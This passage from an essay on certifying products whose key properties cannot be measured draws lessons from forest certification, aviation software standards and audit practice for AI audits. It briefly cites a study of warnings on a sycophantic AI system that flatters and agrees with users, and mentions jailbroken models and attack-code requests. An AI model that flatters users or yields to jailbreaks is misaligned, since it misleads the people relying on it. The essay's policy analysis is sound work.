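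The calculation also gives the value of a reference standard. Suppose *c* is 4*b* and the two cases are equally likely. A survey that revealed which case was true would let the certifier issue certificates only when they did good. The certifier would gain 325*b* half the time and nothing otherwise, so the survey would be worth about 163*b*.

Supporters of early certification would object that, without a certificate, buyers may trust a worse label. Suppose they would otherwise trust an industry's own label, which is deserved only 20% of the time. Each of those labels does harm worth 3*b*. A certificate that is deserved 53% of the time does harm worth about 1.3*b*, so it would be an improvement on the industry's label even though it would fail the 80% test. This is the best argument for certifying early, but it depends on the certificate replacing the weaker label, because the harms add up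 if both stay in use.

The calculation can also include learning. A certifier that loses 600*b* a year for two years and then learns enough to gain 325*b* a year will recover its losses within four more years. If it takes 25 years to learn, recovery will take another 46. Learning by doing is much easier to defend when the property soon becomes apparent, and certifiers would avoid the early losses altogether if they could learn the same things from trial audits.

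The rule leaves out the harm to deserving applicants that the certifier wrongly refuses, who may lose customers once buyers expect a certificate. It also treats mistakes as separate events. One bad forest certificate affects one forest, but thousands of organisations may run the same AI model, so a single mistake in certifying it could harm all of them at once. Finally, the rule adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them. The manager and the certifier usually share the gains, while many of the losses fall on people who had no part in the decision.

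### Consent, disclosure and fair procedure

People can legitimately take risks of unknown size if they agree to them. A patient may join the trial of a new drug even though nobody knows whether it works. Similarly, a hospital could choose to buy a certified AI system if it understands that nobody has validated the criteria.

A patient in a clinical trial knows she is in one and bears most of the risk herself. A hospital cannot consent for its patients, and a timber buyer cannot consent for villagers whose stream may fill with mud. Consent can therefore justify a certificate between two informed businesses if they alone bear the risk, but it does little to justify a public label.

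*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that a certifier could solve part of this problem by printing a warning that nobody has tested its criteria. The study divided 2,610 people into four groups who dealt with a sycophantic AI system (one that tends to flatter users and agree with them). One group saw no label, one saw a notice that the system was an AI, one saw a warning that it was sycophantic, and one saw that warning with an explanation of the effects.

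The plain notice made no detectable difference. The two warnings had small effects on people's moral trust in the system, reducing it by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and slightly lowered their opinion of its objectivity. They had limited effect on how much its advice influenced people. Warnings about certificates may work differently from warnings about chatbots. Still, a certifier that relies on a disclaimer to avoid misleading readers should check whether it changes what they do, not only what they say they think.

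Specialists may benefit more than the general public from being told that the criteria are unvalidated, because they can look for the missing evidence themselves. When a certificate is aimed at the public, it is odd to print a warning against relying on it next to a logo meant to encourage trust. If people heed the warning, the certificate loses most of its value to the seller, and if they don't, the certifier has not solved the problem.

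Fair procedure is a more promising source of legitimacy. A court's verdict has authority even though courts sometimes convict innocent people, partly because both sides were heard and can appeal. The FSC made a similar claim for its own decisions. Before its founding assembly in 1993, the interim board had favoured a foundation without members, which would have been simpler to run. Participants distrusted an organisation in which they would have no say, so the board agreed to support a membership association with separate chambers. Synnott says this was probably the assembly's most important decision. He thinks it gave the FSC a credibility that no other forestry scheme had, and that it improved the FSC's decisions because members contributed expertise that would have been expensive to buy.

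The arrangement led to strong disagreements that nearly wrecked the first General Assembly in 1996. Consultants who attended as observers then recommended against copying the arrangement, and the Marine Stewardship Council, which sets rules for certifying fisheries, was founded without members.

Counsell and Loraas argue that the FSC's practice fell short of its principles. They found its complaints procedures cumbersome and biased towards certifiers and their clients. The contract between the FSC and its certifiers was secret, and one of the report's authors had to sign a confidentiality agreement to read it. The FSC did not consult civil society groups in the countries it selected as priorities for growth. A scheme that bases its claim to legitimacy on fair procedure is especially vulnerable to such criticisms.

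Even a perfectly fair procedure can settle only some of the questions. Members can decide what counts as a high conservation value, and how the harm of an undeserved certificate compares with the benefit of a deserved one. These are partly questions of value, and the people affected have a better claim to answer them than a certifier does. In terms of the decision rule, a vote can legitimately set the ratio of *c* to *b*, and with it the accuracy that certificates must reach. But even if every member of the FSC agreed that 80% was good enough, someone would still have to visit the forests to find out whether the certificates were that accurate.

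A good complaints procedure can help by giving outsiders a way to report mistakes. It works best for harms that people notice and care about. For example, villagers will complain if a logging road cuts them off from a burial ground, but an orchid can disappear from the next valley without anyone complaining.

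## What can be certified in the meantime

A certifier that cannot tell whether a product has a property can still, for example, certify a narrower fact or describe how the developer built the product. For any such statement, it matters whether anyone can check it and whether readers will mistake it for the broader claim that the certifier could not support.

### A narrower fact

The FSC certified a narrower fact when its members disagreed about recycled paper in 1999. Its label stood for well-managed forests, but usually nobody knew which forests recycled fibre had originally come from. Recycling also wasn't always beneficial. Synnott mentions the cost of hauling waste over long distances, and poor families who lose free firewood when waste wood goes to factories. Others argued strongly that the FSC had to certify recycled products anyway, because many industries were using increasing amounts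 of recycled fibre.

In January 2000 Synnott and Anna Jenkins, who was drafting the policy, decided that the FSC should stop trying to endorse recycling. Certifiers would state only that a product was recycled, not that it was good for forests or people. The board agreed in principle, and the controversy died down. The FSC still had to define "recycled", but an auditor can use a factory's purchase records to check whether a product meets such a definition.

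The solution worked because some buyers wanted to know exactly this fact. A company that has decided to use recycled paper does not need the FSC to judge that decision. Similarly, a hospital that must keep patient records inside the country could use a certificate showing that an AI system stores its data there, even if nobody can certify that the system is safe.

Other buyers may still read too much into the label. Someone who associates the FSC with healthy forests could easily assume that recycled paper with an FSC label protects forests. A "recycled" label is at least much more specific than a "green" one, and the certifier can help by leaving out words such as "responsible".

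### Why engineers certify the development process

Makers of safety-critical software cannot measure the property they care about most, the rate of catastrophic failure. For a failure that would prevent an aircraft from landing safely, regulators commonly use a limit of about one in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) explains one way to arrive at this number. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has 10 systems that could each fail catastrophically in 10 ways, there are 100 possible failures. For none of them to be likely in the fleet's lifetime, each must happen less than about once in a billion hours.

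Testing cannot establish such a low rate. If software fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* hours is e^(−λ*n*). The 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / *n* ≈ 3/*n*

After 1,000 hours without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 per 1,000 hours. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 10⁻⁹ per hour would take 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand.

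The same bound applies to tests of AI systems. If a model gives working attack code for none of 500 test requests, the upper bound is 3/500, or 0.6%. If people then send it a million such requests a day, as many as 6,000 could succeed.

Even this bound holds only if future use resembles the test. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, give the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts running on 1 March 2016, it works correctly for 35,040 hours and then fails on the next leap day. They reject many statistical models of software reliability for this kind of reason.

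*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examines possible shortcuts. The first is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

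They also considered having three teams write separate versions of a program, with the majority deciding each output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, evidently because different programmers find the same things difficult.

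Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. If an engineer begins with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, the odds are even that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. To be confident after that test that the program will run for a million hours, the engineer must have had strong reasons for confidence before the test began.

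In aviation, those reasons come from the way developers work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognises DO-178C as the main software standard. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* describes the guidance as objectives for the development process, activities that meet them, and evidence that the developer has done so. For example, developers must be able to trace each requirement to the code and tests that deal with it, and people outside the development team must check some of the work. The standard has five software levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Under the previous edition, DO-178B, level A software had to meet 66 objectives, level B 65, level C 57 and level D 28.

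An auditor can verify most of this from records. DO-178C also warns that developing software to a certain level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". Its readers are mostly engineers and regulators, who are likely to notice the warning.

One reason following more objectives might make failures rarer is that a good process can make it likely that a program has no faults at all. If there is a 99% chance that it has none, there is at most a 1% chance that it will ever fail, however long it flies. In *Explaining Certification*, Rushby gives the example of the Airbus A320 family, whose roughly 100 million hours without a catastrophic failure support a rate of around 10⁻⁸ per hour. He finds it almost easier to believe that the software is perfect than that it contains faults that appear even less often.

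This argument does not help with large language models, because nobody thinks they are free of faults, and developers publish the rates at which their models misbehave. A careful process may still lower those rates, but someone has to measure by how much.

### Whether a good process is evidence of safety

Process certification still needs validation, because process is only an indicator of safety. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, complained that 22 years after the standard appeared, nobody had published data on how well it worked. By then, more than 22,000 certified jets were in service, and investigators had not blamed software failure for the loss of any aircraft carrying passengers. Daniels found this record comforting but surprising. He worried that people trying to cut costs might drop an important requirement, because nobody knew which requirements were important.

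Daniels cites a study in which Andy German used automated tools to look for anomalies in aircraft code and found no significant difference between code at levels A and B. This is weak evidence against the standard, since level A has only one more objective than level B and an anomaly may never cause a failure. Daniels proposes a better experiment, in which separate teams would check the same open-source program to different levels. Researchers could then compare the number of defects each team found with the effort it took.

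In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found little improvement since their earlier paper. There was little hard evidence that recommended practices work. Engineers who use IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-critical systems, still could not agree on what following it shows about a system's reliability.

DO-178C's objectives are meant to ensure that code meets its requirements, but the standard relies on a separate safety process to ensure that the requirements are safe. Software could therefore be correctly certified as compliant and still cause a crash. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The software did what its requirements specified. Daniels had already noted that this was true of most earlier incidents involving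 aircraft computers.

Even an excellent record justifies only modest confidence in a process. Suppose a method has produced *n* ultra-reliable systems in *n* attempts. According to Littlewood and Strigini, an observer who started with no opinion should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes the chance is 92%, and it takes 998 successes to reach 99.9%. The calculation also assumes that the new system is similar to the old ones, which is doubtful for a new generation of AI models.

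Rushby attributes aviation's safety partly to factors outside the standard. Investigators study every accident and publish what they learn, a few experienced companies do most of the work, and aircraft designs change slowly. An AI company could adopt similar paperwork within a year, but it would not have this history. Until someone compares developers' processes with their results, a process certificate, such as one under ISO/IEC 42001, is best treated as evidence about how a developer is managed.

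### Auditing what is easy to audit

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power explained why auditors end up examining processes. He described how auditing had spread in Britain since the 1980s from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other public services. Auditors could not easily observe whether a university taught well, so they examined its system for monitoring its own teaching. Universities responded by producing the records that auditors needed. In Power's account, auditing increasingly became a check on an organisation's own controls, and it reassured the public without necessarily showing that the service was good.

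He thought this could go wrong in two ways. An organisation may keep the audit away from its real work, for example by giving the paperwork to a special office, which organisation theorists would call policy-practice decoupling. Or the audit may change the real work, as when teachers spend time on whatever the auditors count. This is harder for auditors to notice, because by their measures the university is improving.

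Power's explanation of why auditors come to prefer things that are easy to check fits much in forestry and AI. An FSC auditor can check a monitoring plan more easily than a population of owls, and the certificates that AI companies already hold cover how the companies are managed. But things that are easy to check may still matter, and only a study of outcomes can show whether they do. An auditor can easily check whether a company has closed its old logging roads, for example, and closing them may have helped the large mammals in central Africa's certified forests.

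### Reports without a full opinion

Accountants have standard ways of reporting when they cannot give a full opinion or do not intend to. The table shows how an accountant might word each kind of report on what a company says about its forest. The forest details are invented.

| Type of report | Typical wording |
|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | "In our opinion, the account is fairly presented." |
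| Limited assurance | "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the account is not fairly presented." |
| Agreed-upon procedures | "We walked 40 survey lines and found signs of owls on 12. We express no opinion." |
| Disclaimer | "We do not express a conclusion, because the company kept no records of wildlife before this year." |

Limited assurance is the closest to an ordinary certificate. The accountant does less work than for reasonable assurance and accepts a greater risk of being wrong. Under IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the work must still raise readers' confidence by an amount "clearly more than inconsequential", which allows a wide range of assurance levels. In the model reports in IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025), the accountant states that the level of assurance is "substantially lower" than with reasonable assurance,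 but gives no figure for either. Limited assurance also requires suitable criteria, so it cannot make up for missing criteria.

Readers may not notice the difference between limited and reasonable assurance. Kristy Hodge, Nava Subramaniam and Jenny Stewart tested this in *Assurance of Sustainability Reports* (2009), an experiment on how people judge companies' environmental and social reports. Assurance made the information seem more reliable, but its level made no significant difference by itself. Readers did have more confidence in reasonable assurance when it came from a leading accounting firm. Accountants may understand the double negative that begins "nothing has come to our attention", but it is a poor way to tell other readers that the assurance is limited.

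Another ecologist could check the agreed-upon procedures report by walking the same 40 lines. Such a report also normally warns that further procedures might have revealed other matters. But the client helps choose the procedures, so an AI developer could ask for the three tests its model is sure to pass. Every finding would be accurate, and a customer who saw a respected firm's name on the report might still think the firm had approved the model. The reports are most useful to readers who can choose the procedures themselves, such as a hospital about to buy a system.

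A disclaimer is the hardest of these reports to mistake for approval. The IAASB's model disclaimer omits the usual summary of the work, presumably because a long list of procedures would reassure readers.

Disclaimers could be valuable where the law requires audits, although no developer will pay for one to put on its website. If several AI auditors reported that they could not reach a conclusion because nobody had defined an acceptable level of risk, legislators would have a clear record of what was missing, which vague favourable reports would not give them.

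### Checking a developer's claims

Auditors can also check the claims a developer has already made about its product. Suppose a company states that its model refuses 95% of requests for attack code and that its staff review every serious incident within a day. An auditor can check both claims without a general definition of safety, by repeating the refusal test and comparing the incident log with the reviews.

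The claims have to be specific enough to be false. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) points out that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a claim of dependability is useful only if it is explicit. An auditor cannot check a statement like "We take safety seriously." If auditors refused to examine such statements and published their refusals, companies would have a reason to write more specific ones.

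The weakness of this approach is that the company chooses the claims. A developer whose model is easy to jailbreak could make ten true claims about its data centres and say nothing about jailbreaks. Brundage and colleagues would therefore have auditors verify the claims and also compare the company's systems and practices with its own safety policies, applicable regulations and industry best practices. This would expose many omissions, although "best practice" may only mean what most companies do.

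Readers also need to see which claims the auditor checked. The words "independently verified" at the top of a company's safety report could apply to every sentence below them or to one table. An auditor could reduce the confusion by marking each verified claim and listing important subjects the company made no claims about.

### Safety cases

A safety case combines a developer's claims into one argument. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) quotes a common definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The definition also describes the argument as compelling, comprehensible and valid, but Holloway and Graydon leave those adjectives out because a document can lack these qualities and still be a safety case.

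A simple safety case for a hospital's AI assistant might look like this:

1. **Conclusion:** The assistant will not cause a patient to receive a dangerous dose.
2. **Supporting claims:** It flags at least 99% of dangerous doses, and a pharmacist catches the rest.
3. **Evidence:** Results from 2,000 test prescriptions, and records of pharmacists' corrections.
4. **Assumptions:** The test prescriptions resemble real ones, and pharmacists stay as alert when the assistant has already approved a dose.

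A reviewer can check the evidence and decide whether the conclusion follows from it. The assumption about pharmacists looks doubtful, since people may check less carefully when a computer has checked first. If the hospital had simply certified the assistant to a standard, perhaps nobody would have written this assumption down.

Holloway and Graydon demonstrated the problem by reconstructing the argument behind DO-178C. The standard's writers presumably had reasons to think that its objectives would make software safe, but the reasons connecting the evidence to the conclusions were often hard to discern. Rushby warns that when the argument for a standard is not explicit, a system can meet every requirement and be certified even though the standard does not suit it.

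Safety cases can be unreliable. After a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, crashed in 2006, an independent review found its safety case worthless. The developer of a system, or someone it pays, usually writes the case, and it is easy to collect evidence for a conclusion that everyone already believes. To counter this, a developer could pay a separate team to argue that the system is unsafe, and publish both arguments.

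A safety case also does not supply a missing criterion, so its reviewers still have to judge whether the argument is good enough, and they may disagree. But they can identify the step they disagree about, and someone can then collect evidence on it. A safety case is of little use to the person buying a shelf, who will not read it, but it is a better basis for improving criteria than a certificate with no published reasoning.

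### Certificates that expire

Some certifiers might issue a certificate now and limit the damage by making it expire soon. A formula for software testing in Littlewood and Strigini gives an idea of how soon. If an observer starts with no opinion and sees a system run for *n* hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failure is *n*/(*n* + *t*). A certifier that wanted to be 99% sure of no failures could issue a certificate for only about 10 hours after 1,000 hours without failure, or about 100 hours after 10,000.

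Those periods are too short to be practical, but it is sensible to make certificates last longer as the evidence grows. This works only if somebody would notice a failure and if the system and its use stay the same. Because AI systems change so often, Brundage and colleagues would combine regular reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's management, with new reviews after a major release or serious incident. They would use automated monitoring for things that change from day to day.

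Readers may assume that a certificate is right if it hasn't expired. Expiry dates protect them against changes to the system since the audit, but not against a criterion that never worked. A certifier that uses the same bad criterion every year will keep renewing bad certificates, and a long series of renewals will make them look more trustworthy.

A scheme could avoid this by giving the criterion an expiry date as well. For example, the FSC could have allowed certifiers to use a provisional test for high conservation values for five years, and then required them to stop unless an independent study found that it worked. Companies that wanted to keep their certificates would have had a reason to pay for the study and let the researchers into their forests. They would also have lobbied for an extension, as they did over intact forest landscapes, so the scheme would need to make extensions difficult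 from the start.

### Audits that can only report failure

An auditor who can recognise serious failures but not success could publish the failures and issue no certificates. Butler and Finelli similarly concluded that feasible experiments could disprove a model of how ultra-reliable programs fail together, but not confirm it.

Others can easily check a reported failure. If an auditor finds a universal jailbreak or a bulldozed burial ground, a second auditor can try the jailbreak or visit the site. An auditor also does not need a threshold for acceptable risk to report that a model broke into a real company's network.

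Readers are most likely to misread an audit when the auditor reports nothing. A developer could advertise that auditors had examined its model and found no failures, and customers would treat that as a certificate. Forbidding such advertising in the auditor's contract would not stop journalists and competitors from drawing the same conclusion from a missing report. A better remedy is to publish a report on every system audited, listing the time spent, the access allowed and the methods used, so that readers can judge how much a lack of findings means.

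Few companies will pay for an audit that can only make them look bad. If audits were voluntary, companies that agreed to them would see their failures published, while competitors that declined would not. Governments would probably have to make the audits compulsory, or fund them and choose which systems to audit at random.
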